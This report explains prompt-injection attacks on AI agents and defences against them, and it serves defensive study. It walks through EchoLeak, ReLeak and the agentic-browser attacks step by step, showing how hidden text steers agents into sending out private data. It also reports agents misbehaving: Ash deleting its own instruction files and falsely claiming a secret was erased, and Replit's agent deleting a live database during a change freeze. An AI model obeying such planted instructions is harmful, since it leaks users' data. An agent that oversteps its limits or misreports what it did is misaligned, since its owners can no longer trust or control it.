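Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, an advantage over AgentDojo. Gray Swan works with some of the developers it ranks, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nvidia's model ranked at the bottom for injection even though Gray Swan had developed a dozen new benchmarks with Nvidia.

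A low rate on this tracker may also be due to its shorter tasks. The security vendor PromptArmor tests models on longer tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so the claim needs an outside check. *FrontierBreach* also calls itself the only known benchmark to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon, which Gray Swan's 2.5% for Carbon contradicts.

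### Training a model to ignore injections

One way to protect an agent is to train its model on attacks. An automated attacker writes injections and tries them on the model, and the developer keeps the ones that work. The developer then trains the model to continue the user's task when those injections appear, and can repeat the process on the improved model.

Google DeepMind (2025) used this method on Gemini 2.5 and reported a much lower attack success rate, with no significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks. But in one email scenario, according to SecurityWeek, an adaptive attack that succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 still succeeded 53.6% of the time against the hardened Gemini 2.5.

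OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for working attacks on the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. OpenAI later used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks.

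The training taught GPT-5.6 Sol to resist GPT-Red but did not make it noticeably harder for outside attackers to beat. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card, Sol scored 20.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 20.8%. This may be partly because GPT-Red is, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, poor at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in its ability to carry out attacks hidden in images.

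Astra's results are better evidence for training. OpenAI expanded the same approach, and attacks from the newer contest succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against Sol. The company's internal tests show a larger improvement, from 96.23% of indirect injections resisted to 99.79%. That would cut the attacker's success rate to about an eighteenth, while the outside test shows a fall to about a third. The two tests use different units, but OpenAI's use of GPT-Red both to train the model and to write the internal test probably explains part of the gap. OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so training on attacks may not explain all of the improvement, even on the outside test.

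Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily make training better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

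The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. In the worst case, attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection and in 11 against the other. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates don't estimate everyday risk. The difference of eight tasks could be partly due to chance, although the copy trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups.

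They attribute this to automated attackers repeatedly rewording an attack that works. Both attackers include a check meant to force variety, but it measures differences in wording, so trivial edits can satisfy it. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it trained on thousands of successful attacks unless the developer also reports how many different kinds there were.

The same researchers built a system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attacker for finding a new kind of attack. They also trained the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models tested. Without attacks, Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of its tasks after training, compared with 61.86% before. That is a gain of three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which is too small to show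 that the training improved the agent but suggests it did little harm.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads incoming text and scores how likely it is to contain an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the harness can delete the text, stop the agent or warn the user. A company can add a classifier without retraining the agent's model, which is attractive to a supplier such as the accountant's.

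Setting the threshold is difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. Out of 10,000 emails, it will probably flag the attack and about 100 harmless emails. If the harness deletes whatever the classifier flags, the accountant loses about 100 harmless emails for every attack it stops. If the harness prompts her about each flagged email, she will soon click "allow" without reading.

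Discarding flagged documents can severely reduce the number of tasks an agent completes even when the classifier is right, because a genuine document may contain both an injection and information the agent needs. In one of the tests that Help Net Security describes, PromptGuard, a publicly available classifier, blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But it discarded each flagged document whole, and the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks. An attacker could exploit this defence to stop a firm's invoices from being filed by adding injections to them.

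Classifiers also miss attacks. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier in a real product. Developers generally use classifiers as one layer among several. In Gemini, Google combines them with adversarial training, removal of suspicious links and requests for user confirmation. Layers help most when they fail on different attacks, but a classifier and a model trained on the same attack examples may well fail on the same attacks.

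### Attackers who know the defence

The results for both defences depend on whether the attacker can adapt. SecurityBrief reports that the basic defences in Google's 2025 study greatly reduced the success of simple, fixed attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* argues that testing with weak attacks reveals little about how vulnerable a system is.

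The broadest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Each defence faced attacks tuned to it, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human red teamers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

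CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% had shown the same thing for one model, and Nasr and colleagues showed that it was common among published defences. A near-zero rate against fixed attacks is therefore very weak evidence that a defence will last. Later defences may not all fail as badly. When the PIPETTE researchers let attackers revise their injections around 250 times, the attackers broke at most four of the 40 difficult tasks (10%). That is far below 90%, but more than twenty times the rate for ready-made attacks on the wider benchmark. The researchers were also testing their own defence, as the designers of the twelve defences had done, and an outsider with a reason to break it might do better.

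A reasonable objection to adaptive tests is that they give the attacker too many advantages. One of Google's automated attackers receives a probability score from the target system for each injection it tries. A stranger who emails the accountant gets no such feedback, may not learn whether the assistant opened the message, and could not realistically send 250 versions of the same invoice.

But if the assistant is on sale, the attacker can subscribe to it, connect his own mailbox and revise his email there until it works. He still won't know what is in the accountant's mailbox or what she has asked the assistant to do. Google's tests include this difficulty by requiring one injection to work across many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen. CAISI's attacks worked in three settings they weren't written for, so not knowing these details may not stop him for long.

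## Flaws found in email assistants, browsers and live agents

Security researchers often test attacks on their own accounts, working as that attacker would. When an attack succeeds, they tell the vendor, and they usually publish only after the vendor has fixed the flaw. They publish a *proof of concept*, which shows that an attack is possible against a product people use. It doesn't show that the attack has had any victims, or how often it would succeed on other people's accounts.

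### EchoLeak, stage by stage

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mail and files she can open and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending the employee one email. The team named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account.

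The attacker has no access to Copilot. He sends an email and waits for the employee to ask Copilot something while she works. She doesn't have to open the email or click anything, so researchers call the attack *zero-click*. Several safeguards had to fail in turn for it to succeed.

The first was Microsoft's classifier for incoming text, which let the email through.

When the employee then asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the outsider's email along with internal documents. The model received both as one text, with nothing separating the email from the firm's material. Reddy and Gujral class this as a breach of least privilege.

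The model followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive details and writing them into a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from answers, but it didn't recognise every link format Copilot could use.

A link would have worked only if the employee clicked it. The finished attack used an image address instead, and the program showing the answer loads images automatically. The employee saw no prompt to approve contact with an outside server.

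A *content security policy*, which lists the domains from which a page may load material, should still have blocked the image because the attacker's server wasn't on the list. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The service requested the attacker's address, and the request carried the stolen details to the attacker's server. Copilot's answer didn't name the email as a source, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

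Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and finished them in May. It made the repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The advisory and the research came out on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Researchers carried out the EchoLeak attack, no customer is known to have lost data, and Willison's list of similar flaws in commercial products goes back to April 2023. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling EchoLeak the first case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a product in use, and in describing earlier attacks as largely theoretical. EchoLeak is more useful for its details than as a first case. The model followed an outsider's instructions, but the theft also needed a link filter that could be bypassed, automatic image loading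 and an overly broad list of allowed domains, all of which Microsoft could fix without changing the model.

A list of approved domains is a weak control in other products too, because approving a domain approves every service on it, and an attacker needs only one that passes data on. Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a flaw in the assistant of the email program Superhuman. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile message could make the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical. Superhuman had allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a Google form will store data contained in a request to fetch it. PromptArmor found the flaw, and Superhuman fixed it. OpenAI's 2023 rule that its browser could only fetch pages would not have stopped this attack, because fetching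 the form was enough to send the data.

### Copilot after the repair

Researchers broke Copilot's security several more times in 2026. In June the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's search of a company's mail and files. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the victim had to click one link to a real microsoft.com page. The link contained a question, which Copilot ran as if the victim had typed it. Copilot could then search the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image.

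Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such output into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved domain with a service that fetches images from any address, much as the Teams service had done for EchoLeak. The attacker could access whatever the user could, including one-time login codes that were still valid.

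Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale. SearchLeak scored 6.5, a medium rating, on the industry's common ten-point scale, while EchoLeak had scored 9.3. According to The Next Web, SearchLeak scored lower because it requires the user to click.

Varonis found another flaw, CoSnitch, mainly in the consumer version of Copilot. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso* reports that the researchers kept asking Copilot how its web addresses worked until it described an undocumented setting. With that setting, a prompt would run as soon as a logged-in user opened a link. An attacker could also plant instructions in the assistant's memory, and changing the account's password didn't remove them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August 2026.

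The team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, returned on 3 December with ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that all three begin with an email that gets past the same kind of classifier as in 2025. They differ in how the data leaves:

| Attack | What the user did | How the data left | Repaired |
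|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot a question | An image request through a Teams service | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | An image request through Bing | By June 2026 |
| ReLeak, by image | Asked Copilot a question | An image request through Bing | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, by document | Asked Copilot a question | Microsoft's background processing of a file Copilot had created | 11 November 2026 |
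| ReLeak, by code | Asked Copilot a question | Code running in a sandbox that should have had no outside connection | 17 September 2026 |

The document route could work even after the user closed the chat, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. The researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the quickest fix took four to seven weeks and the slowest took 12 to 16.

In every row, text from an outsider directed the model, and the data left through a service that Microsoft ran or trusted. Blocking one of these routes left the others open. An administrator listing the ways data could leave Copilot in 2025 would probably have missed the software that processes new files in the background, because people don't usually think of it as one of the assistant's tools.

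Researchers at Cato, which sells security products, conclude that "too little progress has been made". Injection still worked on Copilot more than a year after EchoLeak, but that doesn't show whether Copilot had become harder to attack, because researchers publish their successes and seldom say how many attempts failed. For ReLeak, the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, so it may have searched far more widely than it could in January 2025.

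No victims are known for any of these flaws, but the evidence that there were none varies in strength. An employee whose data was stolen through EchoLeak would have noticed almost nothing, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is more informative because the company runs the servers and can search its records, though outsiders can't check the statement. The assurance for ReLeak is weaker, since Cato says only that it isn't aware of any affected customers.

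### A warning after the action

SearchLeak worked partly because a safeguard took effect slightly too late. Salt Labs, another security research team, found a clearer case of the same fault in Manus, an agent that carries out whole tasks for its user on a server.

TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes Salt Labs' tests of the AI agent Manus. The tests became public in October 2026. Salt Labs connected Manus to a Gmail account and sent the account an email with hidden instructions. Manus identified them as malicious and told the user, but the researchers concluded that it had started to follow them and that a separate safety mechanism had interrupted it. They then sent an email containing a small program that the mechanism didn't recognise in time. Manus ran the program on the server and warned the user afterwards.

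The program did nothing harmful. The test showed that a stranger could run his own code by sending an email, but not how much he could then have accessed. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the vendor has fixed it.

A warning like this can still help someone clean up, but it can't prevent anything. The accountant might read that her assistant had detected a malicious email and reasonably assume the assistant had done nothing else with it. A tester who scored Manus on whether it flagged attacks would have given it full marks for both emails. To catch the fault, the tester would have to check what ran on the server and when, as AgentDojo checks the mailbox or bank account after a task.

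Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* shows that hostile text could make the Manus agent open its internal code editor to the internet and send the address and password to an attacker. Manus had a tool for opening such connections and could use it without waiting for a person's approval.

### How browsers keep sites apart

Email assistants read one mailbox or one company's files, but an agent in a browser can reach every site where its user is logged in. Browsers have a rule meant to keep those sites separate, which was introduced in 1995 according to the University of Washington.

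The *same-origin policy* stops content from one origin from reading or changing content from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, roughly one site. Suppose the accountant has her bank open in one tab and a stranger's page in another. Her browser holds cookies, small pieces of data that keep her logged in, and sends them to the bank with each request. Without the policy, the stranger's page could use her login to fetch her account page and read the balance. The policy stops the stranger's page from reading the bank's page, even if it displays that page inside a frame.

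The same-origin policy restricts web pages but doesn't cover an agent, which sees what the user sees and often needs several sites at once, for example to copy an invoice total into a payment form. If a malicious page gets the agent to follow its instructions, the agent can read the user's bank page and send the contents back. The browser doesn't block this because the malicious page never accesses the bank's page itself.

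The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated attacks of this kind in January 2026. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four zones: the conversation with the agent, the outside company's servers that run the model, the sites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. The attacks come from data crossing between zones in one of four ways:

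- Outside text enters the conversation, which is an injection.
- Private data from a site enters the conversation.
- Something in the conversation changes the user's state on a site, for example by logging her in.
- Data from the conversation leaves in a request to the internet.

An injection alone could make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Combined with an outgoing request, it leaked what the user had said in the chat. When the agent could also fetch private pages, attackers could steal data from other sites, because the browsers attached the user's cookies to the agent's requests. Injection, outgoing requests and access to private data make up Willison's lethal trifecta. Some of the tested browsers had guardrails on outgoing requests, but the researchers usually found an indirect channel around them.

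In one attack, a hostile page made an agent silently log the user into the attacker's account. The user might then type private information into it, thinking the account was their own.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so readers can't tell which browsers had the flaws or whether anyone has fixed them.

Access to a mailbox increases the risk, because many sites send login links and codes by email. Cyber Security News (2026) reports research by Zenity Labs in which a browser agent could read a login message in Gmail and use it to take over another account. The company's examples included the social network X and Claude.ai, and a stolen Claude.ai account may be connected to Gmail, Google Drive and Slack. An agent with permission to read mail may therefore be able to enter accounts that its user never connected to it.

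### Seven browsers compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), two University of Washington researchers, tested named products in late January and early February and presented their study, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, in April 2026. They built harmless web pages containing facts such as which animals a fictional Alice likes, placed some of these pages inside or beside pages from another domain, and asked each agent questions that would reveal what it had read.

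| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when asked | Reads a password shown as dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
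| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An attacker needs an agent that can read another site's content and send it somewhere. Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet could do both. Edge's agent could read every open tab but couldn't type into a page, so a successful injection could have done less. Firefox's agent was the most restricted. It received only the text of the page in view, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, which also made it the least useful for completing tasks.

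The table records what the agents did, so a "No" may mean either that the browser made the action impossible or that the model declined to take it. Only a restriction in the browser would stop a cleverly written injection. Firefox shows the user the exact text it passes to the model, so in that case the software clearly imposes the limit. In most of the other cases, the researchers couldn't tell whether the browser or the model was responsible.

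The researchers carried out the full theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions. A page read private content from a frame inside it, and a frame read private content from the page around it. The second is more worrying. Most sites that hold secrets now forbid other sites to display them in a frame, but many pages with private content carry advertisements, which are often frames from other companies.

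For Claude, Chrome and Comet, the researchers showed that the agent had the necessary access, but they didn't find an injection that worked. Simple instructions placed in a page failed, and one agent replied that it couldn't follow instructions embedded in web content. Claude for Chrome worried the researchers most because it is a browser extension that can run its own code inside any page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner reported their findings to all seven vendors more than 60 days before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. The researchers had deliberately not tried to write sophisticated injections, because others had already broken these agents many times and they wanted to know what would happen after an attack succeeded.

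OpenAI's position makes sense if the problem to fix is the model's resistance to injection. The University of Washington researchers reply, in effect, that the same-origin policy used to protect the bank's page whatever a hostile page contained, and that this protection is now only as strong as the agent's resistance. Even with a model as resistant as Claude Opus 5, this replaces a fixed rule with a low but unknown probability that an attack succeeds. A user who wants the convenience may accept that risk. The researchers' paper advises people to avoid agentic browsers for now, while on their website Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend caution and describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but safer.

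Outsiders have little public information to help them choose an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of what developers disclose about their agents, puts Perplexity's Comet at the highest level of autonomy it found and reports that Comet proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT's agent uses for sensitive operations. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, but the survey found no safety evaluation of Comet as an agent and no third-party testing, though Perplexity may have run tests that it didn't publish.

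### Leaks without an attacker

Data can also cross between sites without an attack. Several of the browser agents remembered earlier conversations. After a series of tests on different pages, Comet could list all of Alice's animals, including those from pages on other domains. If one of those pages had been a fake bank site with a false telephone number, the agent might later have given that number to a user who asked how to call her bank, even if the page contained no hidden instructions.

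Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a benchmark for such crossings and found that existing browsers often broke the policy in ordinary use as well as under attack. Some of those crossings will be what the user asked for. When the accountant tells the agent to copy a total from her mailbox into her bank's payment form, she is asking it to move data between origins. Without information about her intent, a count of violations can't separate that transfer from a leak.

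The fix that Trail of Bits proposes, extending the same-origin policy to agents, has the same difficulty. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could contact any site. If it contained one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could contact none, because nobody could tell which had influenced the model. The accountant could safely have a supplier's page summarised, but the payment would be impossible. Costa and colleagues' strict rule about untrusted data has the same drawback.

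The rule would also miss attacks that stay within one site. In another Trail of Bits demonstration, a hostile direct message on Instagram made an agent collect the user's contacts or snippets of her messages, and the attacker could receive them through Instagram's own chat. The rule would allow this because only one origin is involved. The same applies to webmail, where a stranger's email arrives and stolen data leaves through the same site.

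### Two weeks with live agents

Each product flaw like EchoLeak involves one attack path through one product. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a more open-ended test in *Agents of Chaos*. They set up agents with real accounts and invited 20 AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents.

The agents ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source harness for a personal assistant that people run on their own devices. The user picks a model, and OpenClaw connects it to messaging services, tools, a memory and a scheduler. Text files hold the agent's personality, its instructions and what it remembers about its user, and OpenClaw adds the main ones to the model's prompt at every turn. The agent can edit all these files, including its instructions. By default, the scheduler wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. On a personal computer, OpenClaw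 can by default access every file, password and service.

Shapira and colleagues used separate virtual machines instead, to keep their own files out of reach. Each of their six agents had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the *shell*, the command line that controls a computer. Some had administrator rights. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it.

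The agents therefore had to work out whose requests counted, and often got it wrong. Asked by someone other than the owner, an agent called Ash handed over a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with the person asking. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number in its owner's mail. When the same person asked for the emails themselves, it disclosed the number along with bank and medical details. (The researchers had invented the owner and planted the details.)

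When a researcher adopted the display name of Ash's owner in a Discord channel where Ash already knew the researcher, the agent checked the fixed account number behind the name and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash had no record there of the earlier attempt. It accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. Putting the owner's account number in the agent's permanent instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but the same agent may also use email and other services that identify people differently.

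In the clearest case of indirect injection, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. He could still edit the document, and later added new rules. Ash followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and, without being asked, sent the link to another agent. Ash had accepted the document when it was harmless, which let anyone who could edit it give Ash instructions later.

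Some of the damage happened without anyone lying about who they were. A woman who wasn't Ash's owner asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed a drastic alternative. When she approved, it reset its local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner couldn't use the agent's email until he reinstalled it, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Anyone relying on Ash's account would have been misled about what had happened, as with the models that refused in words after making a forbidden tool call.

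Agents also used up their owners' resources. Two agents told to respond to each other's messages kept going for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, which is cheap, but nothing in their setup would have stopped them. A researcher filled a mail server by sending ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each.

The agents also withstood several attacks. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on false system messages and claims of authority, and refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents. Another refused to forge an email's sender address, no matter how the researcher reframed the request. Jarvis, which had given away private emails, refused to alter the stored records even though it was technically able to. An agent named Doug noticed that a researcher was making the same requests to it and to its neighbour Mira, and warned Mira, which then became more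 cautious.

In one of these successes, the agents reasoned poorly. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both agents disbelieved him and confirmed their view by messaging the Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the story had been true.

Many of the requests the agents refused looked like attacks, and many of those they granted looked like ordinary office work. This fits Ye and colleagues' measurements, which suggest that models recognise the style of an attack better than they recognise who is entitled to ask. However, the evidence from these agents is a handful of cases that the researchers chose to pursue.

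The configuration also made failure easier, because nobody had restricted the agents' tools and they had administrator rights, which a careful owner would not give an email assistant. The study also doesn't show how agents behave when left alone, because the scheduler was faulty for part of the time and people started most of what the agents did. On the other hand, the attackers were researchers who knew one another and were working on a toy system, so they had less to gain than a thief would.

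Shapira and colleagues count at least ten significant security breaches, but they didn't set out to measure how often agents fail. Nobody could calculate a rate from their record, because they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several people had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. One of the eleven published failures, in which Ash emailed its contacts a false accusation against a named person, happened after the two weeks ended. The results can't be used to rank the models either, because the Kimi and Claude agents worked on different servers and faced different people using different tricks.

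## Attacks and exposure observed in the field

Researchers found the flaws in Copilot, Manus and the browser agents by looking for them. Other people have also begun to write instructions aimed at AI systems, some as a joke and some to steal, and several teams have searched web pages and email for these instructions.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, used Gemini to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. Most pages with such phrases were educational material about prompt injection.

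The real injections Google found were mostly pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone, or attempts to influence AI summaries and search results. Some site owners wanted to keep agents away, and one directed them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data, but the example Google gave was a site owner's experiment. Others told the assistant to delete all the user's files, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

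Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no totals, so this could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, do give totals. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages per million addresses. Two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections, which the researchers sorted by purpose. Some have more than one:

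| Purpose of the hidden text | Injections | Hosts (roughly, sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
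| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl injections themselves, and the main targets were programs that copy websites' content. Most of the injections were part of a dispute about scraping. Fewer than one in a thousand tried to steal data, although 157 injections in the top row contained commands, including some to delete files or databases. About 87% of all the injections were invisible to human visitors.

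Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 3.9% for plain-text pages, and 8% when small models were given those pages. Plain text lacks the markup that shows a sentence is hidden, so a harness that converts pages to plain text may make its agent easier to fool. The rate for unprocessed server responses was 0.2%, but a quarter of those runs failed because the text was too long for some models. The models had no tools and most of the injections were not serious attacks, so these rates don't estimate the risk from a determined attacker.

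In the same week as Google, the security company Forcepoint published examples with a clearer criminal purpose. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), one contained a complete PayPal transaction for an agent that can make payments. Another tried to steer payments to a donation link, and a third looked like a test of which AI systems would respond. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that Forcepoint's sample had ten examples, which is enough to show that people have attempted payment fraud but not how often.

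Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint suspected organised tools because the same wording appeared on several sites, but this is weak evidence because people also copy jokes and anti-scraping notices. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections, and the most common, with 3,504 copies on 373 hosts, is only a request for random numbers.

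### Email and criminal tools

Common Crawl contains no private email, which an attacker can send directly to a chosen target, such as an accountant. On 7 October 2026 Barracuda, which sells email security, described a phishing email aimed at both the recipient and her AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The attacker wanted the recipient to open a password-protected attachment. If she overlooked the email, hidden text in it could make her assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

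Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. The assistant wouldn't need permission to make payments, because the employee would make the transfer. A false summary can do harm if somebody acts on it, although Forcepoint calls a browser agent that can only summarise "low-risk".

Criminals can buy tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, from late July 2026, describes subscriptions to these tools on closed forums, starting at about $150 a month. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before she accepts it, where her AI assistant may read it. Proofpoint wasn't sure that one of the PDFs would work, because an agent might not process the part of the file that held the instruction.

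Proofpoint, which sells email security, had not seen criminals use hidden text regularly or at large scale. The company suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works.

### Known victims

Google, Barracuda and Proofpoint identify nobody who lost money or data to a prompt injection. *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026), by the security vendor Darktrace, reports a handful of documented victims.

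Agents have also caused losses without a malicious web page or email. Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, reports that malicious add-on packages for OpenClaw, the harness used in the two-week test with live agents, drained cryptocurrency wallets. In a case with no attacker, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database of more than 1,200 executive records during a freeze on changes, according to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026).

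### How tool servers moved onto the internet

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. When Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024, most servers ran on the user's computer. The application running the agent started the server and exchanged messages with it directly, so an outsider needed access to the computer to reach the server. The first specification also allowed connections over a network but left authentication and authorisation for later.

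A revision of the MCP specification dated 26 March 2025 added optional authorisation based on OAuth, a common standard that lets one program use an account on another without holding its password. Like Modbus, MCP had network connections before it had a standard way to control access, though the gap lasted months instead of decades. The revision did not add a login to servers that were already online.

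By October 2025, *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) had described thousands of community-built servers and six registries that listed them. Many servers still use older forms of access control. According to an Astrix Security figure quoted by gentic.news, 53% use static credentials, which stay valid until somebody changes them.

Authorisation controls who can use a server, but not what the server sends back. In late 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning error messages addressed to his AI agent. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the messages contained requests for the computer's login name, the location of the project's code, and the agent's instructions and permitted tools. The connection had a valid certificate for the company's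 domain, so checking the sender's identity would not have exposed the problem.

Alibaba Cloud said it sent the messages to counter suspected automated abuse and would stop sending them as prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any other user's agent supplied any.

### Counting servers and add-ons

Published counts of MCP servers measure different things, and most come from companies that sell security products. Trend Micro's figure of 492 servers exposed to the internet with no authentication most directly measures how many servers anyone could access. The figure appears under 2026 in a gentic.news summary table that gives no method. Some of those servers may have been test machines with nothing valuable on them.

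OX Security, a software security vendor, examined 15,465 servers listed in public indexes. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the company found no vetting by the marketplaces and that some entries pointed to expired domains. Anyone who buys an expired domain can respond to agents still configured to contact it. Other servers were reachable through consumer tunnels, services that can make a program on a home computer accessible from the internet. In a separate test, OX Security found that nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it.

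Straiker has a catalogue of 17,651 servers and says that 4,242 of them (24%) have at least one known vulnerability. The catalogue is not a scan of the internet, and an attacker may have no way to reach a flawed server that runs only on somebody's laptop.

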